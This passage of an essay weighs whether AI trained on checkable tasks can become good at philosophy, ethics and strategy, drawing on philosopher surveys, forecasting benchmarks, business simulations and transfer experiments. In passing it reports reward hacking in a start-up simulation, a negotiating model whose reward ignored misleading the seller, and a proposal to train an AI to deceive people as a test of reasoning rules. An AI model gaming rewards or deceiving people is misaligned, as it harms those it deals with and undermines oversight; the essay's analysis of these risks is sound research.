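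This selection effect makes philosophy's record look worse than it is. One way to allow for it is to check how many problems on an old list have since been solved. Chalmers compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, published in 1912. Philosophy Now's *The P Word* reports universal consensus on the solutions to ten of Hilbert's problems and partial consensus on another seven, whereas none of Russell's problems comes close to that level of agreement.

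Relabelling can't explain this result, because one of Russell's problems would count as solved even if scientists had solved it. But the problems on the two lists weren't equally hard to begin with. Hilbert looked for problems that were difficult but within reach, while Russell introduced readers to questions that philosophers had already failed to answer for centuries.

Russell's problem of induction shows how part of a question can move from philosophy to mathematics. He asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. Solomonoff induction is an exact rule for learning from the past, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The rule gives more weight to shorter programs that reproduce the data, and why it should do so is still a question for philosophers.

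Mathematics and physics also have unchecked questions, so whether a question has a check depends more on the question than on the field that studies it. The continuum hypothesis holds that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Mathematicians have proved that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it. In a survey from late 2020, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) asked philosophers whether the hypothesis is nevertheless definitely true or false. About 38% of those who answered thought so and 29% thought not. The same survey found no majority for any interpretation of quantum mechanics, even though physicists have confirmed the theory's predictions extremely well.

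Conceptual work of the kind Ruthenis describes can be checked, but usually only late. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. To fit the measurements, phlogiston had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, which gain weight when they burn. A good concept should keep working on new cases, and phlogiston didn't. A philosopher's new concept may not get that kind of test for a long time, and nobody knows in advance what the test will be.

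The selection effect also makes C1 ambiguous. If AI found a reliable method for studying consciousness, people might call the result a new science, and philosophy would still seem to have made no progress. C1 should therefore be about the questions that are philosophical today, whatever people call them later.

### The checks philosophers already have

Proof checkers can test philosophical arguments for validity. Williamson considers logic a partial exception to his remarks about models, because logicians do find precise and informative laws. But philosophers can dispute the checker's rules. In the survey, 54% of respondents favoured classical logic and 26% a non-classical one, and 12% thought some contradictions are actually true. A checker built on classical logic would reject this last group's arguments without showing that they are wrong.

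Formal decision theory allows exact calculation. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did, and gives these expected winnings:

closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about. If q is the probability that the million is already in the closed box, the winnings are:

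closed box only: q × $1,000,000

both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. A computer can verify every line of this calculation, and also that evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, but it can't verify which calculation a rational person should use.

Simulation has the same limit. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? A computer can run the experiment a million times and find that about half of the runs land heads but only about a third of the wakings follow heads. People who answer one-half and people who answer one-third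 already knew both of these results. In the survey, 28% answered one-third, 19% answered one-half, and most gave some other response.

A single counterexample can refute a general claim. Philosophers have long discussed the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. You have a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most people would say you don't know what time it is. Cases like this seem to show that the theory is wrong, and philosophers have known about them since at least the 1960s. Yet 24% of respondents still accepted the theory or leaned towards it. Some may have had a stricter meaning of "justified" in mind, which shows how easily people can avoid a counterexample in philosophy.

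A check for consistency can also find real mistakes. Williamson's example is a lottery with 100,000 tickets and one winner. If you accept a statement exactly when it is at least 95% likely, you accept that the winning number is at least 5,001, and also that it is at most 95,000. But you can't accept that both are true, because the probability of that is only 90%. The only thresholds that always avoid this problem are 0% and 100%. The calculation shows that you have to give something up, but it doesn't settle whether that should be the threshold or the principle that someone who accepts two statements should accept both together.

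These checks are useful for training, since a model that learned to avoid invalid arguments and contradictions would be a better philosopher. But the checks only eliminate bad combinations of views, and they usually leave several good ones.

Williamson's advice to build models would make philosophy less dependent on any one judgement, but no easier to score. He warns that relying on counterexamples is "error-fragile", because philosophers who misjudge one case may discard a true theory and never return to it. When they work with models, they don't reject a model because of one counterexample, and they replace it only with a better model. To decide which is better, they have to compare the two in several respects, including simplicity and how well each explains what the other explained. A program can easily record whether a theory has a counterexample, but developers don't know how to automate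 the judgement needed to choose between two imperfect models.

### How much philosophers disagree

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take part in their survey, and 1,785 did, most of them from the English-speaking analytic tradition. On Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking only the closed one. On the most general question in ethics, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 31% consequentialism (the view that only results matter). Some chose more than one answer.

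These figures show how poor a verifier a single expert would be. Suppose developers scored answers to Newcomb's problem by asking a philosopher chosen at random from the 752 who took a side. The philosopher would accept a two-box answer about 56% of the time and a one-box answer about 44% of the time. If taking both boxes is right, the factor J, which measures how much of the training signal survives a verifier's errors, is

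J = 1 − 0.444 − 0.444 ≈ 0.11

If taking one box is right, J is about −0.11, and training makes the model worse. Either way, the model slowly learns the more popular answer, and asking more philosophers would only make it learn that answer faster.

Philosophers agree on some things. About 80% accept that there is an external world and that we can know about it, which was one of Russell's problems. But when Bourget and Chalmers asked for the strongest reply to a sceptic about the external world, no reply was chosen by more than 23%. An answer key could therefore be used to reward the right conclusion, but not the right argument for it. On practical questions, 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. This agreement could come from good arguments or from the kind of people who become philosophers.

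The survey probably also overstates disagreement, because there is little point in asking philosophers questions they all answer alike. The same kind of selection makes philosophy look harder than it is. Despite their disagreements, most philosophers think the field has made progress. About 42% said it has made a lot, 47% a little, and only 4% none.

If philosophers had a good check, it should change some minds. Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009, and among people who took part in both, most views gained or lost less than two percentage points over the eleven years. These are net changes, so some individuals may have switched in opposite directions. Among departments as a whole, the largest shift on any answer was 7.5 points, and many of the shifts were towards views that younger philosophers favour. Much of the change seems to have come from new people rather than from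 old opponents persuading each other.

### Forecasts, safety arguments and ethics

Many people outside philosophy also do work that is hard to test. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, uses the term "conceptual research" for research that is hard to evaluate with experiments or formal methods. His examples include predictions about the long-term future, political argument, and arguments that a new AI system is safe to release. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

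He thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than the rest. A forecast made in 2025 about AI in 2027 was hard to check at the time, but anyone can check it by 2028. The claim that a future model won't kill everyone has a factual answer, though nobody can test it without running the model. In both cases, developers can train on similar questions that they can already check, such as short-term forecasts, old forecasts, and safety arguments about systems that can do little harm. Ethics has no such practice questions. People can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but not whether the settled opinion is correct.

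Ethics is harder to check than philosophy in general. Some questions about the mind or language may depend on results that neuroscientists and linguists haven't reached yet, so, like long-range forecasts, they could eventually be checked. Many moral arguments also depend partly on facts. Philosophers disagree about whether fish feel pain, for example, and researchers may one day settle that question. But no experiment would show how much a fish's pain matters compared with a person's.

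Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that some questions in ethics have no objectively correct answer. If so, an AI might need to extend human ideas to new cases in whatever way people would endorse after reflection, and teaching it to do this might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching science. A verifier would then have to measure what people would endorse after long reflection, and nobody has a record of that. Carlsmith nevertheless expects that sufficiently advanced AI will be capable of good philosophy by default. He worries more about whether it will be disposed to use that ability.

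Dai replied that developers may have no solution to the feedback problem, and that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers contradict each other so often, even within one tradition. Of the survey respondents who chose exactly one of the three main ethical theories, at least 62% are mistaken if only one theory is right. Developers who train AI on human philosophy would have to impose one tradition on everybody, have AI reproduce the whole range of views with all their mistakes, or find some compromise. Dai considers none of these acceptable.

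## Strategy and ethics: late feedback and disputed answers

P2 groups strategy with ethics as fields without a good verifier. But a business plan eventually makes or loses money, and both its supporters and its critics can see which. People who disagree about whether it's wrong to eat meat have no such result to wait for.

### How many trials a plan needs

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) describe strategic decisions as commitments that shape an organisation's long-term performance, such as entering a new market. These decisions are hard because a lot is at stake, their parts depend on each other, they are difficult to reverse and they have few precedents. Feedback also comes late and reflects luck as well as skill.

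Luck alone is a serious obstacle. Suppose a company's product launches succeed half the time, and an adviser proposes a new method that would succeed 60% of the time. To find out whether the new method is really better, the company would have to try both methods many times. Assume it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing the real one. The number of launches it needs with each method is

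n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The first bracket comes from the two error rates, the second measures how much luck affects the results, and the last is the size of the improvement. The company needs about 770 launches in total. If it knew that the old method succeeds exactly half the time, about 195 launches with the new method would be enough. If the new method succeeded only 55% of the time, the company would need about 3,120 launches, half with each method.

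A company that launches one product a year would need centuries to see the results of hundreds of launches, and its customers and competitors would change long before then. Most strategic decisions happen only once, and nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected plan.

The factor J is also low here. If developers reward a plan whenever it succeeds, they reward the better plan 60% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time:

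J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

The result of a single launch is about as weak a signal as a random philosopher's answer to Newcomb's problem, but more launches would at least show which plan is better. Strategy offers few trials, so developers can make progress by finding similar tasks that finish sooner.

### Practice at forecasting

Every plan depends on predictions, and many predictions about public events come true or fail within weeks. Developers usually score them with the Brier score:

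penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% would give 0.30, and saying 50% would give 0.25. A model therefore gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its own probability estimate.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The model searches for evidence, makes a forecast, and receives its reward once the outcome is known. Its forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training.

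Training a model on questions that have already been resolved avoids the wait for feedback. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, where lower is better, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model from late 2025. The difference is tiny, but the small model cost about 5% as much to run.

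*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may have read the answers to old questions during pretraining. The survey also notes that rewarding a forecast for a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened. A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen, and only a large set of forecasts can show whether the forecaster's probabilities are good.

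### AI against human forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so they typically gave the real outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports an average of −0.26, which is far too close to zero to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). Individually, the professionals still did better, since four of the ten beat every individual bot.

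ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The p-value for the best system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41. That system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

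The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. It adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the newer systems might also be copying the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objections are reasonable. The comparison on Metaculus avoids the first objection because its professionals answer current questions, and the gap has almost disappeared there too.

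In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, and he thought they were close to human performance. He works with a company that makes one of these systems.

AI has also done well at a task closer to business. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise more money through crowdfunding. The fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the answers. The best human predictions were right for about three of every five pairs of projects, and the top AI models were significantly more accurate. The human participants were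 346 managers and only three trained investors, so the contest is weak evidence about how AI compares with expert investors. The predictions were also about which projects the public would fund, not which ones would become good businesses.

### Simulated companies and real prices

Developers can run a business simulation as often as they like, but *Business Arena* (2026) describes a conflict between realism and ease of scoring. Real markets contain hidden information and have no single correct course of action. Simpler markets are easier to score because they leave out much of what makes business difficult.

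Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years, dividing its research budget between an established technology and a new one. The researchers changed the names and rewrote the background so that models wouldn't recognise the exercise. Several models from early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students. But later and generally stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than the students because they put too much money into the old technology.

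This looks like evidence that strategic skill lags behind checkable skills, since the same models had improved at science questions. But the score combined profit, total revenue and revenue from the new technology, and the standard instructions didn't specify which to pursue. GPT-5 made relatively high profits, so an owner who cared only about profit might have been satisfied with it. When the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, so a misunderstanding about the goal doesn't fully explain its result. The newest models they tested date from December 2025.

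Newer simulations use a single quantity as the goal, which avoids arguments about what the goal should be. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran farms, coffee roasters and shops that traded with each other for 90 simulated days, and were scored on net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. In *FM-Bench* (2026), a model manages a football club for 20 simulated seasons, and an ordinary program calculates the final score without a judge. Every model lasted all 20 seasons, while simple scripted managers failed in seven of nine runs.

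Simulations can also have flaws that allow reward hacking. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a 500-day test in which 14 models each ran a start-up company and only three finished with more money than they started with. Its designers used fixed rules because they saw a weakness in an earlier test, where an AI playing a supplier could reward a model for unrealistic promises.

Negotiation has a natural score, namely the price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to buy household goods from another model. For a completed deal, the reward was

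reward = (budget − price paid) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the buyer has $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 gives the buyer a reward of 0.75. Walking away gives zero, and offering more than the budget gives −1. At first the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. It soon learned to open very low, so for a while many negotiations ended without a deal. It then learned to persuade the seller, and eventually got better prices than models more than ten times its size.

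The buyer practised against a language model that could never sell below cost, so it's unclear how well it would do against people. The reward also left out much of what matters in a real negotiation, such as whether the buyer misled the seller and whether the seller would want to deal with it again.

### What the practice tasks leave out

A strategist usually needs a conditional forecast, such as what will happen to sales if the company raises its prices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that its skill on conditional ones is still uncertain. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier, and specialists told Alexander they thought it was still behind superforecasters on them.

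Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a company about the effect of a decision. Companies often raise prices when demand is strong, so high prices may go with high sales without causing them. To see directly what a price rise does, a company would have to live through the same year twice, once with the rise and once without it. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the comparison that real strategists lack. This comparison doesn't show how well skill at the game carries over to real decisions.

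Forecasters also do badly on some unprecedented subjects, including AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but it solved one in September.

The largest omission in forecasting tournaments is choosing the question, since somebody else has already decided what is worth predicting and written the rules for settling it. A camera company in 2000 could have forecast film sales accurately every quarter without asking whether people would soon take their photographs with phones. Good Judgment makes a related complaint that ForecastBench's questions don't come from people with decisions to make. A developer could score a model's choice of questions by whether the answers improved later decisions, but the results would again be few, late and heavily dependent on luck.

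### Three views of what makes a moral answer right

Carlsmith asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. A verifier would have to measure different things depending on what, if anything, makes an answer right.

On one view, the answer to a moral question is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, like whether a number is prime. There is then a ground truth for a model to find. People's moral judgements may track it to some extent, but developers can't measure how closely without an independent source of correct answers. If they train a model on those judgements, they don't know the value of J, or even whether it is positive.

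People might still know some of these facts. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we know things we can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they move too far away for us to observe. This is a good reason not to treat uncheckable claims as unknowable, but it doesn't give us a way to score answers to disputed questions, where people on both sides believe they know the answer.

On another view, the right answer is whatever we would endorse after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Bentham's Bulldog says that this would make ethics easier for AI, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. Developers could start by giving people facts, arguments and several weeks to think about pigs, and then training a model to predict their conclusions. Ethics would then be much like strategy, because the true answer would come late and be expensive to get. The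 model could practice by predicting what people conclude after short periods of reflection before it predicts what they would conclude after longer ones.

But someone would have to decide what counts as careful reflection. People who hear the arguments in different orders may reach different conclusions, and no experiment shows which order is right. Carlsmith adds that people may differ in how they would develop their values, as well as in the values they start with. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, an AI that supplies the arguments could also push people towards the conclusion it predicted.

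The remaining view is that moral questions have no right answers. A computer could still detect contradictions and factual errors, such as false claims about pigs, but even a perfect moral verifier could detect nothing else. If people still want AI to extend their moral ideas in their own way, as Carlsmith suggests they might, it would make sense to train on their approval, though developers would have to decide whose approval counts.

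### Advice that people like

Aharoni and colleagues (2024) measured approval of AI's moral judgements in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

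These studies show that models no longer among the best could already write moral advice that people like, but not that the advice was right. The participants had no answer key, so their ratings for correctness recorded only whether they agreed. In a society that accepted slavery, most readers might have given low ratings to advice to free the slaves. People may also rate advice more highly because it has a warm tone or a tidy explanation. Even if the right answer is what people would endorse after long reflection, a quick rating is a poor guide to it.

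Professional ethicists might be better than the public at noticing bad arguments, but they disagree about the conclusions, so their approval doesn't prove an answer is correct either. A forecaster who is wrong loses points when the question resolves, however persuasive they were, but a persuasive moral adviser who is wrong may never get a bad score.

### Building in a theory of morality

Developers might choose one of the three views and design AI around it. Dai warns against this, arguing that an AI built on a false metaethical theory (a theory of what morality and values are) could be disastrous.

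If moral facts don't depend on us, an AI that follows human values may pursue the wrong goal. If there are no such facts, an AI built to find and obey them would also go wrong. And if developers assume that people can't be mistaken about their own values, they will see no reason for AI to help people think about those values. Dai suspects that many AI safety researchers have made this assumption without noticing, because their designs don't address how people should reason about values.

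No experiment can show developers which theory of ethics to choose. Bentham's Bulldog notes that even the claim that morality depends on our idealised attitudes can't be verified. Philosophers also disagree. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, about 62% favoured moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts, and 26% rejected it.

Carlsmith gives the best reply, although he wasn't responding to Dai. He agrees that a good future probably depends on getting such questions right, but he doesn't think we have to answer them now, or even know how we will. We could instead build AI that follows instructions and doesn't act against us, and use it to help people keep working on them. We don't need a theory of metaethics to know that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. When an AI is unsure about a philosophical question, it can often ask us.

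This is a good answer to anyone who thinks developers must solve metaethics first. It doesn't make AI neutral, because a model that gives moral advice has to give some answer, and training on ratings favours popular ones. Carlsmith also describes a case where asking people wouldn't work. Suppose an AI can predict that people will call its behaviour manipulative if it describes it one way and acceptable if it describes it another. To ask the question fairly, it would already have to know what counts as manipulation. His reply is therefore strongest where people can still notice a mistake and reverse it.

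P2 describes ethics much better than strategy. Strategy has a slow and noisy verifier, but some of its parts have faster ones. In short-range forecasting, for example, AI had roughly caught up with professionals by the end of 2026. It is still very hard to check whether a plan was the right choice when nobody can try it twice. It is also very hard to check whether the plan had the right goals, as the battery company example showed. Where people disagree about which goals are worth achieving, that part of strategy is ethics.

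## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to philosophy

P3 is the premise that too little of the skill AI gains from tasks people can score will carry over to philosophy. The main reason to doubt it comes from human evolution.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and have children. General reasoning ability and certain intuitions both helped, and people later applied them to questions unrelated to survival. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this has given us some real philosophical knowledge, such as that the external world exists and that logical positivism (roughly, the view that unverifiable statements are meaningless) is false. Developers want AI that thinks clearly about important subjects, so they train it for something much closer to philosophy than what evolution selected for. We should therefore expect AI to get further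 in philosophy than we have.

This is a good reason to reject the idea that a skill develops only if something rewards it directly. But people apply the same ability to reason to engineering, and they have become far more reliable at engineering than at philosophy. For example, they can build aircraft that hardly ever crash but still disagree about Newcomb's problem. An AI that repeated this pattern might match human experts in both fields, which would make C1 false, and still give philosophical advice too unreliable to depend on.

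The argument also assumes that people have a fair amount of philosophical knowledge. If selection never favoured true moral beliefs, our moral intuitions may just be the ones that helped people raise children, and a model trained on our writing would inherit them. Someone who suspects this will find the comparison with evolution much less encouraging.

Bentham's Bulldog considers another worry, that an AI that has never felt pain might not be able to see why pain is bad. One reply is that models learn human intuitions from text, and current models already classify pointless, intense pain as bad. Another is that people could build conscious AI if consciousness turned out to be necessary. The first reply works for familiar cases but is less reassuring about new ones, where the text contains no human judgments to learn from.

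### Consistent and still wrong

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that better reasoning may make a model's beliefs more coherent without making them true. Suppose someone believes that animal pain doesn't matter, and also that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog. A careful thinker will notice the conflict, but can remove it by giving up either belief. Training on mathematics could make a model excellent at finding such conflicts without helping it decide which belief to drop.

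Bentham's Bulldog hopes that the training needed for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would also produce accurate starting intuitions. For example, people often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't. This is plausible for mistakes that also affect checkable work. A model that ignored the difference between a thousand and a million would fail at engineering too, so training would correct it. But training might not correct a model that was wrong about whether animal pain matters, because it could still design good bridges.

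### Ability and inclination

Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it. A barrister, for example, may be able to give a balanced account of a case but still give a one-sided one.

He expects AI to become good at philosophy by default because an AI that is better than people at everything is, by definition, better at philosophy. Such a system would know how we would apply a concept like manipulation to a situation we had never encountered. The hard part would be getting it to act on that knowledge.

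This doesn't tell us whether philosophical ability would come early or late on the way to superintelligence, and C1 is about AI that has overtaken engineers but perhaps nobody else. Carlsmith accepts that the timing may matter. He says that if skills don't spread easily, developers may need specialised data and a lot of tedious work to get philosophical ability early. He also suggests a better reason to expect transfer, which is that much of philosophy may just be clear thinking, combined with logic, attention to the facts and habits that have worked in fields with right answers, such as preferring simple theories.

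A model may write a bad essay because it can't do better, or because training taught it to write what people like to read. Practice at proofs might fix the first problem but wouldn't help with the second.

### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, has proposed a way to make good reasoning carry over deliberately. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, he suggested writing down rules for good reasoning and testing them. One such rule is to state your hypothesis before you look at the data. Another is to ask what you would conclude about a political dispute if the two parties swapped places. The process would go roughly like this:

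1. Measure how different sets of rules affect an AI's accuracy on questions whose answers people can find out.
2. Choose the set that works best, keeping it as small and simple as possible.
3. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
4. Ask an AI that follows the rules the questions that nobody can check.

The set of rules has to be small because a huge one could contain somebody's preferred answer to every question. Shulman would also like to test the rules on very hard problems with known answers, for example by checking whether an AI given only the data available in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics. He warns that there are few independent tests of this kind, because an AI that has learned the right answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

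Bentham's Bulldog describes a version with several superintelligent AIs that form beliefs in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might rely more on general principles. People would see which did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about philosophy.

The proposal could settle much moral disagreement, because many moral disputes depend partly on false factual claims. Shulman's example is the exclusion of women from various professions, which people used to defend by claiming that admitting them would do harm. An AI with accurate habits of thought would have rejected those claims whatever its views on ethics.

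### Two rules with the same score

Shulman's proposal assumes that the way of thinking that does best on checkable questions will also do best on uncheckable ones. Newcomb's problem shows how this assumption can fail. Two AIs could learn from evidence in exactly the same way but choose differently. One follows evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence, and the other follows causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice can cause.

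The AIs give the same answers to physics questions because these only require predictions. They also make identical forecasts about elections and wars, so their Brier scores are identical. They even agree on how much money people who face Newcomb's problem will win. They disagree only when asked which choice to make. An AI that follows Rule E recommends taking one box, and one that follows Rule C recommends taking both.

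The AIs therefore tie on the tests, and people need another way to choose between them. They might prefer the simpler rule, which is arguably Rule E, because it needs only probabilities while Rule C also needs an account of what causes what. But people trust simplicity because it has helped scientists make predictions, and these two rules lead to the same predictions.

People could test the AIs' decisions as well as their predictions. In everyday life the two rules nearly always lead to the same choice, so the tests would have to include cases like Newcomb's problem. Scoring the AIs by their winnings there would favour Rule E, but philosophers dispute whether winnings show which choice is rational.

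Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning may work differently on uncheckable questions, but doubts that we could get any closer to the right answers. We could at least add philosophical questions that nearly everyone answers confidently, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. That would rule out some terrible ways of thinking, but it wouldn't separate Rule E from Rule C.

### A game that changed a model's philosophy

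Scoring decisions can also favour Rule C. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model played a game against copies of itself in which each player chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, neither got any. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

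Rule E recommends cooperating, because a copy of you will probably do whatever you do. Rule C recommends defecting, because your choice has no effect on your copy's, and defecting earns you one more point whatever the copy does.

The model made 16 attempts at each version of the game, and the researchers graded each attempt by its average score against the other 15. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. The grades are

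cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07

defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

Training compares the attempts in a group with each other, so it makes defecting more likely whenever some attempts cooperate and others defect. Yet a model that always defects against its copies earns 0 points a game, while one that always cooperates earns 1. If the researchers had matched each attempt with an exact duplicate of itself, training would have favoured cooperating.

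After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. It agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way.

The researchers designed the game to produce this effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, practice at a scored game clearly changed the opinions the model gave on abstract philosophical questions, in a direction that depended on how the researchers calculated the score. There is no sign that it made the model better at decision theory. For Shulman's proposal, this means a scored test can favour one side of a philosophical dispute without anyone intending it.

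### From mathematics to other subjects

Most experiments on transfer train a model on one checkable subject and test it on another, and they often find large gains. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice on algorithmic tasks improved a model's results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Practice on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the model stayed poor at the games. In *Milestones over Outcome* (2026), two models trained only on geometry improved on a test of general reasoning, the smaller one from 12.5 to 19.5 and the larger one from 16.5 to 20.0.

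Other results are less encouraging. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9.07% to 24.08% but made it worse at programming. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tested versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, each trained on one of four subjects. All improved at mathematics, but their performance on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless they were trained directly on those subjects.

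Mathematical skill may be easy to improve through training on other tasks because models have already read so much mathematics that almost any training helps them use it. Even training with random rewards improved an earlier Qwen model's mathematics. Models have also read plenty of philosophy, but its quality is much more uneven, so it's hard to say whether training on other tasks would help them draw on the good parts.

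None of these experiments measured philosophy, because they needed tests with answer keys. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) came somewhat closer by including open-ended conversation. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each, some with a verifier that compared the final answer with a known one and others with a reward model (a network trained on human preferences) that scored the whole response.

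| Training | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, with a verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The conversation scores measure how often another language model preferred the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. Training on mathematics alone produced about 45% of the improvement from training on conversation on AlpacaEval, and about 71% on Arena-Hard. The model wasn't just learning the format of a chat, since a version that imitated 5,000 conversations scored only 2.6 on AlpacaEval. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers still didn't match the gains from conversation training, scoring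 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

This is roughly the pattern P3 predicts. A lot of skill carried over, but it levelled off well below what direct training achieves. The result is modest evidence about philosophy, because the model was small and an answer can be pleasant to read without being well argued. Yin and colleagues also found that skill carried over in the opposite direction. The version trained on conversation did almost as well on MATH-500 as the version trained on mathematics, even though its training used no answer key. This suggests that a score based on preferences can teach reasoning, which is a problem for P4.

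### Tests of philosophical reasoning

People who disagree about a philosophical theory can often agree that a particular objection to it is bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this to build a test in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 objections to short argumentative passages, had experts rate each objection, and measured how closely models' ratings matched the experts'.

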